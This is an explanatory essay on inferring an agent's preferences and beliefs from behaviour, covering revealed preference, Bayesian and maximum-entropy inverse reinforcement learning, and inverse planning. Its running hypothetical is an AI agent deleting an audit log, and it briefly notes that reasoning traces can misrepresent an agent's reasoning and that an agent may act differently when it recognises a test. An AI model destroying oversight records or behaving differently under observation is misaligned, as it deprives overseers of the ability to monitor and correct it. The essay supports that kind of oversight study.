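# Inferring an Agent's Preferences from Behaviour and Judging an AI's Actions from Outside

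## What an observer sees and what it tries to infer

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Economists began doing it with shoppers' purchases in the 1930s. Since about 2000, machine learning researchers have done it under the name inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), mostly so that a machine can learn a task from human demonstrations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields, which started separately, arrived at much the same mathematics. An observer can also apply these methods to an AI system, but then faces the further problem of judging whether the system acted acceptably when nobody can see how it decided.

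Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free disk space, and it deletes a folder that holds an audit log, the record of who did what on the system. The agent could have freed the same amount of space by deleting a folder of temporary files instead. At least three explanations fit. The agent may have wanted the log gone, it may not have cared which folder it deleted, or it may have wrongly believed that the folder held duplicates of files kept elsewhere. The user sees the same deletion in each case.

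### Five questions about one deletion

An observer may want to know what the agent wants, what it believes, what it will do next, whether the deletion was permissible, and whether the agent deserves blame for it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

An observer with enough records can predict what an agent will do in familiar situations by assuming it will repeat its habits. This makes prediction look easiest, but those habits may not hold when the situation changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show what a lower one would do. Economists instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences and computed how people with those preferences would behave under tax rates Denmark had never tried. Similarly, the disk agent's past deletions don't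 show what it would do if the user told it that no copies of the log exist. It should leave the next log alone if it had mistaken the folder for duplicates, but it has no reason to if it wanted the log gone.

An action is permissible if it breaks no moral requirement. Blameworthiness belongs to the agent, and means that others can fairly fault it for the action. A good act can come from bad reasons: Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, though hardly for the reasons that demand it. (Whether an agent's reasons can make an act impermissible is itself in dispute; Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, treats much of their apparent force as an illusion.)

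An agent can also deserve little or no blame for a wrong act. A justification shows that an act was not wrong, whereas an excuse, on the account in *What Is an Excuse?* (2018), leaves the act wrong but makes it unfair to blame the wrongdoer in the usual way. Ignorance of fact is a common excuse, but it does not always remove blame. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, a pilot starts her take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on the ground, is engaged. She is still blameworthy if she is to blame for not knowing. So the disk agent's belief that the files were duplicates might excuse it, unless it could easily have compared them and did not.

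Some philosophers apply a much stricter standard, and hold that all blame must trace back to a moment when the agent consciously judged an act to be wrong and did it anyway. One of them, Gideon Rosen, concludes that such moments are so hard to detect, even in one's own mind, that confident blame is rarely justified. If he is right, someone who observes only behaviour has little hope of establishing blameworthiness. The word "blame" also has a causal sense, in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) separates this sense from blame proper, which is a response to moral agents. The disk agent is plainly to blame in the causal sense, but an observer cannot tell from a deleted folder whether it is a moral agent.

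### A model of sequential choice

Most methods for inferring preferences describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice in which what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. It has five parts:

- The states $s \in S$ are the situations the agent can be in. Here a state is the contents of the disk together with the user's instruction.
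- The actions $a \in A$ are what the agent can do: delete the log folder, delete the temporary files, stop.
- The transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- The reward $r(s,a)$ is a number for how much the agent values taking that action in that state.
- The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full size.

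A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. The action value, or Q-value, is what the agent can expect in total if it takes action $a$ now and chooses as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the highest Q-value available in the next state. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

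The three explanations of the deletion can now be distinguished formally. If the agent wanted the log gone, its reward function gives extra reward for the log's absence, so deleting the log folder has the higher Q-value. If it values only free space, the Q-values tie because the two folders are the same size, and it may choose between them at random. The mistaken agent may have a reward function that any user would approve of, including a heavy penalty for losing the log. Its error is in $p$, because it computes Q-values for a world in which the contents survive the deletion. If it also places a little value on temporary files that some program may still need, deleting the supposed duplicates has the higher Q-value.

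In this model, an optimal agent takes the strictly best action every time there is one, yet real choices look partly random. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians usually attribute this apparent randomness to the observer seeing only part of the state that the agent saw. For example, a disk agent that seems to pick folders at random may be following the order of a file listing that the user never looked at.

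To move from the deletion to a verdict on the explanations, an observer can use Bayes' rule, which says how far evidence $d$ should shift confidence in a hypothesis $h$:

$$P(h|d) = \frac{P(d|h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the confidence in the hypothesis before the evidence, $P(d|h)$ is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and $P(d)$ is the overall probability of the evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the user starts out 2% confident that the agent wants logs gone, 78% that it does not care, and 20% that it mistakes log folders for duplicates. An agent that wants logs gone or mistakes them for duplicates would certainly delete the log folder, while an indifferent agent would do so half the time. After the deletion, the figures are about 3%, 64% and 33%, so one deletion is rather weak evidence of what the agent wants.

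Ten such deletions in a row would lower the probability of indifference to well under 1% and raise hostility to about 9% and the mistaken belief to about 91%. The ratio of hostility to mistaken belief would still be one to ten, as it was at the start, because both explanations predicted every deletion equally well. Only observing the agent in a new kind of situation, such as one where it has just learned that no copies exist, can change that ratio. Bayesian IRL applies the same rule to whole reward functions.

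### Revealed preference

The economists' version of the problem is older, and in one way stricter because it began as an attempt to avoid referring to minds at all. In 1938 Paul Samuelson wanted to rid economics of "utility", which nobody could measure, and derive the theory of demand from observable choices alone. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson's axiom yielded only part of the standard theory, Hendrik Houthakker derived the rest from a stronger axiom in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to build a utility function, the very thing Samuelson had wanted to eliminate, from a finite list of purchases.

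In revealed preference theory, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another was cheaper reveals a preference for the first. Suppose bread costs 2 and rice costs 1, and a shopper buys two units of bread for 4 when two units of rice would have cost 2. The next week the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two units of rice for 4 when two units of bread would have cost 2. Each bundle has now been revealed preferred to the other, and no fixed preference in which more is better can explain both purchases. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such cycles of any length.

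By Afriat's theorem, anyone whose purchases satisfy GARP buys as if maximizing a well-behaved utility function. Let $x^t$ be the bundle bought on occasion $t$ and $p^t$ the prices. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) proves that the purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there are numbers $u^t$, and positive numbers $\lambda^t$, such that $u^s \le u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ for every pair of occasions $s$ and $t$. Linear programming can quickly check whether such numbers exist. When they do, the function $U(x) = \min_t\,[u^t + \lambda^t\, p^t \cdot (x - x^t)]$ is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function that explains every purchase.

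Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, treats the theorem as a form of IRL and uses it to test whether an adversary's radar is optimizing anything. The result is a set of possible utility functions. If one function fits the data, so does any transformation of it that keeps the bundles in the same order, so an observer can learn that the radar ranks one response above another, but not by how much.

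### What consistent choice shows about a mind

Passing the test shows that the agent chooses as if it were maximizing some utility function, but not that it actually has one or computes with it.

Passing the test may be easy. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measured the share of all possible purchases that satisfy GARP. In their example with two budgets, it is 82% with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that, for a fixed number of observations and under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. A cycle requires spending heavily on particular goods, and most ways of dividing a budget among many goods spread it thinly. With enough goods, a shopper who picks at random will almost always look rational. This matters for claims about AI. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports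 that a 2023 experiment gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide and found average scores above 0.997, where 1 is perfect consistency, higher than human subjects had scored. Each task had two goods, the number at which each choice tests consistency most strictly, so the result does tell us something. But *Revealed Rationality* also cites a 2025 finding that telling a model to act as, say, an economist makes its choices substantially less consistent, which suggests that the score describes a model under a particular prompt.

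As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, any data are consistent with an agent that values every outcome equally. Economists can rule out this explanation only by assuming that more is better. That assumption is reasonable for groceries, but nothing similar holds for folders on a disk, so an observer can't rule out indifference from any single deletion.

Failing the test is not good evidence of a disordered mind either. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without considering the agent's aims, values or norms. His best-known example is a dinner guest who takes an apple when the bowl holds two but politely leaves the last one. The guest appears to reverse a preference, choosing an apple over nothing in the first case and nothing over an apple in the second. In another example, a guest accepts an invitation to tea but would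 stay at home if the host offered tea or cocaine, because the guest would learn something about the host from the added option.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, adapt the theory to the apple case by removing the options that a norm forbids before testing whether the agent's choices are consistent. This works only if the observer already knows the norm. An observer who can assume any norm can make any choices look consistent by supposing that the agent was forbidden everything it did not pick.

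Beliefs cause the most trouble in the disk example. Beck borrows a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would be wrong, and would make bad predictions about Sam's next meal. The agent that mistook the log for duplicates also acted on a false belief. Even when an agent's belief is correct, an observer can misjudge the aim behind an act. According to *Private and Public Preferences*, a person who joins a riot against the government reveals a preference for rioting over not rioting, but this may be only because staying on the sidelines looked dangerous. Joining the riot therefore doesn't show that the person wants a new government.

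In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) argue that preferences and beliefs are real states of an agent, and that choices are evidence about them even though nobody observes them directly. They compare economics with archaeology, which uses old pots as evidence of how people lived. They reject behaviourism, the view held by some economists that a preference is just a pattern in choices. On that view, an observer who has the pattern right has nothing further to get wrong. Anyone who asks why the AI deleted the log is assuming, at least provisionally, that its choices are also evidence of real underlying states.

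### The evidence an observer may have

If choices are only evidence of preferences, other things can be evidence too. Dietrich and List note that sciences keep expanding what they can observe, and see no principled reason for economists to reject verbal reports or neuroscience as evidence. Someone observing an AI agent may have more evidence than someone observing a shopper.

The observer starts with the agent's actions, which include the deletion and anything the agent did before it, such as opening the log or listing the folder's contents. How to interpret these actions depends on the situation and the instructions. The same deletion is careless if the agent was told to "free some space" and disobedient if it was told to "free some space but keep all records". The observer also needs to know what the agent could see, because the mistaken belief is far more likely if the folder was named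 "backup_copy".

An observer can also use the agent's own statements. When asked afterwards, the agent may say that it thought the files were duplicates, or that it would rather keep logs than delete them. The second is a stated preference, which may differ from the preference its choices reveal.

Many current AI models also write a reasoning trace, the text they produce while working towards an answer or action. A remark in the trace that the folder looks like a copy is evidence that the model mistakenly believed it was one. But the trace may differ from the internal reasoning that led to the deletion, by leaving out a step that mattered or including one that played no part. By Bayes' rule, the remark supports the mistaken belief only to the extent that a model with that belief would have been more likely to write it than a model that wanted the log gone.

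Internal activations are the numbers that a neural network computes between its input and its output. They are part of the process that produced the deletion, so they don't raise the worry about inaccuracy in the same way a report does. But a researcher still has to infer what the activations represent, such as "believes these are duplicates", and that inference can also be wrong.

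## Computing a reward function from observed choices

The earlier percentages for the three explanations of the disk agent's behaviour were based on assumed probabilities that each kind of agent would delete the log. Inverse reinforcement learning derives such probabilities from a reward function and a model of how reliably the agent acts on it. An observer can then compare many reward functions over long sequences of actions.

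### From one answer to a probability for each

Stuart Russell posed the problem as "inverse reinforcement learning" in 1998, although control theorists had studied much the same problem since the 1960s. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) explained that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, a difficulty that has shaped the field since. These functions always include one that is zero everywhere. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested taking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin, which linear programming can find efficiently.

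That rule makes sense for a robot learning from a skilled driver, because the observer can assume the driver is trying to do something, but it would be a bad way to judge the disk agent. An observer using it would choose the interpretation in which the agent gained most from deleting the log, and would pass over indifference only because indifference leaves no margin.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept all the candidate reward functions and gave each a probability. They illustrated the need for this with an agent that keeps returning to a state from which its chosen action leads at random to one of three places. The agent's behaviour is consistent with valuing any of the three. They also proved that if the observer knows the agent's complete policy and the policy is optimal, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the most probable reward function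 under a Laplacian prior. The older method therefore had an unstated prior, which assumes that most states have a reward close to zero.

### The calculation

Bayesian IRL starts from a set of candidate reward functions. Let $R$ be one of them. The observer first gives it a prior probability $P(R)$, then works out the Q-value of every action for an agent with that reward function, and then turns the Q-values into probabilities of action:

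$$P(a|s,R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

In this Boltzmann likelihood, the rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Only differences between Q-values matter, because adding the same amount to all of them cancels out. If one action is worth $\Delta$ more than another, the agent is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as likely to take it, so it makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

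For a record $D$ of several steps, the observer multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions and applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(R|D) \propto P(R) \prod_t P(a_t|s_t,R)$$

The result is the posterior, a probability for each reward function given everything the observer has seen.

The multiplication is valid only if each choice is separate evidence. Ramachandran and Amir therefore assume that the agent is pursuing its reward and not just exploring, and that its policy neither changes over time nor depends on what it did before. An AI agent could easily violate the second assumption. If it can still see its earlier commands and tends to repeat them, ten deletions may provide little more evidence than one.

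The formula also assumes that the agent knows what its actions do, so an observer who suspects that the agent is mistaken about this has to infer the agent's beliefs as well as its rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors. A uniform prior treats all rewards within some range as equally likely. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior suits problems where most states have little or no reward. For tasks with a goal, they suggest a prior that puts most of its weight on very high and very low rewards. They also built a prior for adventure games, where similar situations tend to have similar rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, it makes no difference whether the door is locked.

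### Three deletions, worked through

Suppose the observer considers only two reward functions. Under the first, the agent values deleting the log folder 2 units more than deleting the temporary files, and under the second it values them equally. With $\beta = 1$, the agent deletes the log folder with probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$ under the first reward function and 0.50 under the second.

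The agent now deletes a log folder three times in a row, each time with an equally large temporary folder available. The probability of this is $0.88^3 \approx 0.68$ under the first hypothesis and $0.50^3 = 0.125$ under the second, so the evidence favours the first by about 5.5 to 1. An observer who began with even odds should be about 85% confident that the agent values the deletion.

The table shows how much this depends on the observer's starting assumptions. Each entry is the probability that the agent values deleting the log.

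| $\beta$ | Three log deletions, even prior | Three log deletions, 1% prior | Three log deletions and one of temporary files, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 3% | 63% |
| 1 | 85% | 5% | 57% |
| 5 | 89% | 7% | under 0.1% |

The prior makes the biggest difference in the first two columns. An observer who initially thought that only one agent in a hundred would want logs gone is still 95% sure after three deletions that this one doesn't. At $\beta = 1$, it would take nine deletions in a row for that observer to think the agent more likely than not wants them gone. Two people with different priors could watch the same agent, calculate correctly, and disagree about whether to switch it off.

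The value of $\beta$ matters less when the agent's choices are consistent than when there is even one exception. Whatever the value of $\beta$, a log deletion can at most double the odds that the agent values deleting the log, because an indifferent agent would delete it half the time. But an agent with $\beta = 5$ that valued deleting the log would almost never delete the temporary files instead, so one such deletion nearly rules out the hypothesis. At $\beta = 0.5$, the observer can explain the same deletion as a mistake.

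Choices alone also cannot separate $\beta$ from the strength of a preference. An agent with $\beta = 0.5$ that values the deletion by 2 units behaves exactly like one with $\beta = 1$ that values it by 1, so an observer cannot tell a strong hostile preference pursued carelessly from a weaker one pursued more consistently. Most work on Bayesian IRL treats $\beta$ as known. This is harmless when the researcher has programmed the agent, but it is a substantive assumption when someone is observing an AI system of unknown reliability.

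How an observer should use the posterior depends on the purpose. Ramachandran and Amir proved that someone acting on the agent's behalf can minimise expected loss by averaging the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and following the best policy for that average. But the average can mislead someone who wants to find out what the agent wants. In the example, the average reward function values the deletion at about 1.7 units, which matches neither hypothesis.

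### Single actions and whole paths

The Boltzmann likelihood compares the actions available in one state. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the exponential rule to complete paths, so that a path's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to the total reward along it. The paper derives this rule from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over paths reproduce the averages in the data, such as how many miles of motorway a driver covers per trip. The principle selects the most spread-out of them, which adds no preference beyond those needed to match the averages.

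The two rules can give different results for the same agent. Suppose the temporary files are in two subfolders, each as large as the log folder, and the agent has to open their parent folder before deleting either. An indifferent agent then has three equally good paths, and the path rule gives each a probability of one third. Under the action rule, the agent is equally likely to delete the log folder or open the parent folder, and then equally likely to delete either subfolder, so the log folder gets a probability of one half and each subfolder one quarter. With $\beta = 1$ and even odds at the start, three log deletions make an observer using the path rule 93% confident that the agent values the deletion, compared with 85% under the action rule. The path rule would make the observer more suspicious of the agent only because of how someone had arranged the folders.

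Ziebart and colleagues consider it a defect that the action rule favours paths with few branches and may not give the highest probability to the path with the highest reward. They tested both rules on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They used each rule to predict the routes of 7,403 trips held out from training, given only the start and end of each trip. The path rule's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for the action rule and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. For predicting taxi routes, the choice between the two rules mattered much less than learning the drivers' preferences at all.

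The 2008 method handled actions with uncertain results only approximately, by assuming that chance had little effect on behaviour. A successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, does not need this assumption. Gleave and Toyer (2022) call it the most popular form of IRL at that date in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The agent again chooses step by step, but each state now has the soft value $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ instead of the highest Q-value available there. The soft value is higher when there are more good options. Opening the parent folder is then worth $\log 2$, about 0.69, because two equally good deletions lie behind it. The agent opens it with probability two thirds and deletes the log with probability one third, which matches the path rule.

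Whether that model suits the disk agent depends on how the agent decides. An agent that compares complete plans before starting should behave more like the path rule, and one that chooses each step as it comes should behave more like the action rule. The observer can't tell from the deletion alone which way the agent decided.

### Why the computation is expensive

The worked example was easy because it stated the Q-values. Normally the observer has to compute them by working out how an agent with each candidate reward function would plan, and doing this even once is hard. If a disk has twenty folders and each may be present or deleted, there are more than a million states, and every further folder doubles the number. Rawat and Rust explain that this growth, the "curse of dimensionality", is a problem in both econometrics and machine learning, because researchers in both have to solve the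 decision problem repeatedly while searching for the reward function that fits the observed choices.

There are also too many candidate reward functions to list. If each state can have its own reward, a candidate is a point in a space with one dimension per state. Bayes' rule requires a total over all the candidates to make the probabilities add up to 1, and nobody can compute that total exactly except in special cases.

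Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the total by wandering through the candidates in such a way that it spends time on each in proportion to its posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

1. Start from a random reward function and compute its best policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random, one that differs slightly.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the new rewards. With the policy fixed, this only requires linear algebra.
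4. If some action now beats the one the policy recommends, repair the policy. Since the rewards have barely changed, this usually takes few steps.
5. If the new reward function has a higher posterior probability, move to it. If it is, say, a third as probable, move with probability one third and otherwise stay.

Step 5 uses only the ratio of two posteriors, so the total cancels. Ramachandran and Amir proved that, for a uniform prior over rewards within a suitably narrow range, the number of steps required grows only with the square of the number of states. In tests on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's. The simulated agents were deliberately imperfect. One had stopped learning before it reached the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

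Even so, every move still involves some planning, and a run may need thousands of moves. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reversed the order of work. Getting from rewards to Q-values means solving a planning problem, but getting from Q-values back to rewards takes one line:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

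The ValueWalk method therefore samples possible Q-values. It uses the Q-values directly in the Boltzmann likelihood and computes the corresponding rewards only to find their probability under the prior. The calculation is also smooth enough for the sampler to use the slope of the posterior, so it can make long moves to other plausible candidates instead of small random ones. ValueWalk scaled better than PolicyWalk on problems with finitely many states, and it also works where states vary continuously.

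Sampling still becomes slow on large problems. Variational inference replaces it with optimization. The researcher assumes that the posterior has a convenient shape, such as a bell curve in many dimensions, and adjusts its centre and spread until it fits. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) applied this to Q-values. A neural network estimates each Q-value, how uncertain that estimate is, and how it is correlated with the others. The formula above then converts these outputs into uncertain rewards. The formula contains a maximum, and the largest of several bell-curved quantities doesn't itself follow a bell curve, so the method approximates it with one.

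Bajgar and colleagues compared the new method with ValueWalk on 100 random grids of 64 squares, where the observer saw five short demonstrations by a simulated expert with $\beta = 2$. A good 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained it for 89% of squares and the new method's for 90%. The intervals from AVRIL, an earlier variational method, contained it for only 52%, so an observer relying on them would have been badly overconfident. This is because AVRIL keeps only a single best estimate of the Q-values and so ignores most of the uncertainty about the agent's best policy. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on choosing what to observe, had also found a variational method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable to use.

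The same experiment gives reason to worry about judging an agent by an inferred reward function. When the researchers used the inferred rewards to score the policy that was truly best for each grid, it averaged 64, well below the policies their own methods produced (106 for the new method and 112 for ValueWalk). The demonstrations covered at most 25 of each grid's 64 squares, and the truly best policy went through squares that the observer knew little about and so rated pessimistically. An agent can therefore do exactly what its reward function calls for and still look reckless to an observer whose uncertainty is reasonable.

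The new method also learned to play two Atari games from raw screen pixels, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before. It scored 19.7 at Pong, against 20.0 for a leading method that gives no probabilities over rewards. Methods that estimate a single reward function have been applied at a much larger scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

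When the records come from several agents, a single reward function fitted to all of them may describe none. A company may, for example, run many copies of a disk agent with different instructions. The algorithm in Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, infers both how many kinds of agent there are and what each kind wants. On a small grid with two kinds of agent, one drawn to red objects and one to blue, it sorted all 20 records correctly. With three kinds, it found the right number but got many of the assignments wrong, because agents with different rewards often took similar paths. A separate run on the two-kind problem, with the same settings but stopped after 300 rounds instead of 500, wrongly found three kinds, with no obvious sign of the error.

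### Choosing what to observe

An observer who can set up situations for the agent should pick the ones that reveal most about its preferences. Researchers call this active IRL. Testing the agent where its next action is hardest to predict can fail completely, even though it is the obvious approach.

If the two hypotheses about the disk agent are equally likely and $\beta = 1$, a choice between two identical temporary folders is harder to predict than a choice between the log folder and a temporary folder. But its outcome can't favour one hypothesis over the other, because both give each folder a 50% chance. Offering the agent the log folder or a temporary folder instead gives the observer about 0.13 bits of expected information about which hypothesis is true. The observer can raise this to about 0.16 bits by making the log folder smaller, so that deleting it frees 1 unit less space than deleting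 the temporary folder. An agent that values deleting the log folder will then usually still do so, and an indifferent one usually won't.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found this failure in an earlier method that targeted unpredictable actions. Their test grid had a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. All actions there were equally useless, so the expert chose among them at random. The earlier method kept selecting the jail for demonstrations and learned nothing useful. Choosing situations by expected information, as in the calculation above, led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

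What counts as informative depends on what the observer wants to know. Bajgar and colleagues give one rule for learning the reward function and another for learning to act well. An observer who only wants to copy the agent can stop asking once they know which action it prefers, but one who wants to know whether the disk agent mildly prefers deleting logs or would go to great lengths to do it has to keep asking.

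For the second rule, they proved an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations needed before the copied policy is probably close to the best. It is the first such guarantee for an expert who makes mistakes, but the limit is loose. For a grid of 100 squares with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\beta = 4$, the limit is over a trillion demonstrations for a 90% chance of losing less than 0.1 in total reward. In an experiment on a 100-square grid with only two possible starting points, a variant of the rule that concentrates on the squares an agent actually visits came close to the best policy within 50 demonstrations.

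All of this assumes that the agent responds to a test as it would to ordinary work. If an AI agent recognises choices the observer has staged and behaves differently in them, even the test that is most informative in theory may show only how the agent behaves in tests.

### The same model in econometrics

Economists reached the Boltzmann formula by a different route, called dynamic discrete choice, which models choices as looking random because the observer lacks some of the agent's information. Each action has a hidden bonus or penalty in addition to its Q-value, and the agent always picks the action with the highest sum. If these hidden amounts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the action probabilities for the observer are exactly those given by the softmax rule of maximum causal entropy IRL. One researcher can therefore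 read a value of $\beta$ as carelessness, while another reads the same value as good reasons that the observer didn't see. No amount of data on the agent's choices can distinguish these readings, though the difference matters a great deal to someone deciding whether the disk agent was at fault.

In 1993, the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed that an observer can infer differences in value directly from how often the agent takes each action, without doing any planning. If the disk agent deletes the log folder 88% of the time and the temporary files 12% of the time, then deleting the log folder is worth $\log(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$ units more than deleting the temporary files at $\beta = 1$. ValueWalk similarly reduces the planning needed by starting from values and working back to rewards.

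Such estimates have statistical error. Suppose the user has seen 25 choices, and the agent deleted the log folder in 22 of them. The estimated difference in value is again about 2, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.2. It is fairly clear that the agent prefers to delete the folder, but not how strongly. Unlike a Bayesian interval, this one needs no prior, so it is useful to people who can't agree on one.

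Confidence intervals are harder to obtain when actions have long-run consequences and the researcher uses a flexible machine learning model for estimation. Classical econometric methods provide them only if the researcher has correctly specified the form of the reward function, and flexible IRL methods generally don't provide them at all. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026, first posted December 2025) close much of this gap in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. They show that the logarithm of the agent's own action probabilities, $\log \pi(a|s)$, can stand in for the unknown reward. The two may differ, but only in a way that shifts the value of every policy by the same amount. The observer can therefore estimate how much better or worse off the agent would be under one policy than under another without settling on one reward function.

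The observer still has to estimate the action probabilities from data, and errors in those estimates would normally distort the result. Van der Laan and colleagues derive a correction that removes the main part of this distortion. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of observed sequences, and the confidence intervals are valid for large samples.

These intervals measure the uncertainty from limited data, assuming the agent follows the softmax rule. They don't widen if the rule is wrong. The method also treats the discount factor as known, fixes $\beta$ at 1 because choices can't separate it from the scale of the reward, and requires the agent to take every action at least occasionally. The disk agent may well fail the last condition. If it has deleted the log folder every time so far, the simple estimate of how much more it values doing so is infinite.

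## Inferring beliefs and goals together

The methods in the previous section assume that the agent knows what its actions do, so they cannot attribute the deletion to a false belief. People allow for false beliefs when they explain each other's actions. When a man walks to a shop, finds it shut and walks home, onlookers conclude that he thought it was open. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states theory of mind. Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describes people using it both to predict actions from mental states and to explain actions by attributing mental states. Inverse planning does the second by calculation. The observer assumes that the agent plans sensibly and works out which goals and beliefs would have made its actions a sensible plan.

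### From perception to action and back

In a Markov decision process the agent knows the state it is in. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it gets only partial information, such as a folder's name, and holds a belief, which gives each possible state a probability. Such an agent goes through four steps:

1. It perceives something, $o$, which depends on the true state $s$.
2. It uses Bayes' rule to update its earlier belief $b_0$ to a new belief $b_1$.
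3. It works out which actions would best serve its reward function $R$ if $b_1$ were accurate.
4. It takes an action $a$, usually but not always the best one.

Suppose the disk agent is 90% sure from a folder's name that the files are duplicates. It opens the folder and finds an entry written a minute ago, which is 50 times as likely in an original log as in an old copy. Its confidence that they are duplicates should fall to about 15%.

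The observer runs these steps backwards. For a single action, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, give the joint posterior, written here with a reward function for the agent's desires:

$$P(b_0,b_1,R,o,s\,|\,a) \propto P(a|b_1,R)\;P(b_1|o,b_0)\;P(o|s)\;P(b_0,R,s)$$

The last factor is the observer's prior. The others are the probabilities of what the agent would see in state $s$, the belief it would then form, and the action it would take given that belief and its reward function. The action probability is the Boltzmann likelihood again, with Q-values computed from the agent's belief instead of from the facts. The result is a probability for every combination of belief, reward function and state. To find the probability of a particular belief, the observer adds up the probabilities of all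 the combinations that contain it.

The action enters the formula only through $P(a|b_1,R)$, so it is evidence about belief and desire together. Suppose an agent would lose $L$ units of value if the only copy of the log disappeared, and assigns probability $q$ to there being another copy. Its expected loss from deleting the folder is $(1-q)L$. The expected loss is 1 unit both for an agent that values the log at 10 and is 90% sure there is another copy, and for one that values the log at 1 and knows there is no other copy. The two agents will delete the folder equally often, however many times the observer repeats the choice.

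### Judging goals in a maze

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum started with the simpler case of an agent that sees everything and has no false beliefs. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a wall had a gap. An agent heading for the goal behind the wall would have gone through the gap, so going round the wall suggested that it wanted a different goal.

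The researchers compared people's ratings with three inverse planning models. One assumed a single fixed goal, a second allowed the goal to change along the way, and a third allowed a stop on the way to the final goal. They also tested a simple rule that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards. The model with changing goals matched the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The simple rule reached 0.96, the model with stops 0.93 and the fixed-goal model 0.82.

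The simple rule did so well because most paths clearly led towards one goal. It failed when the agent's latest moves were ambiguous but its earlier ones were informative. People then rated one goal nearly twice as likely as another because the agent had gone round the wall, while the rule's ratings for the two were about equal.

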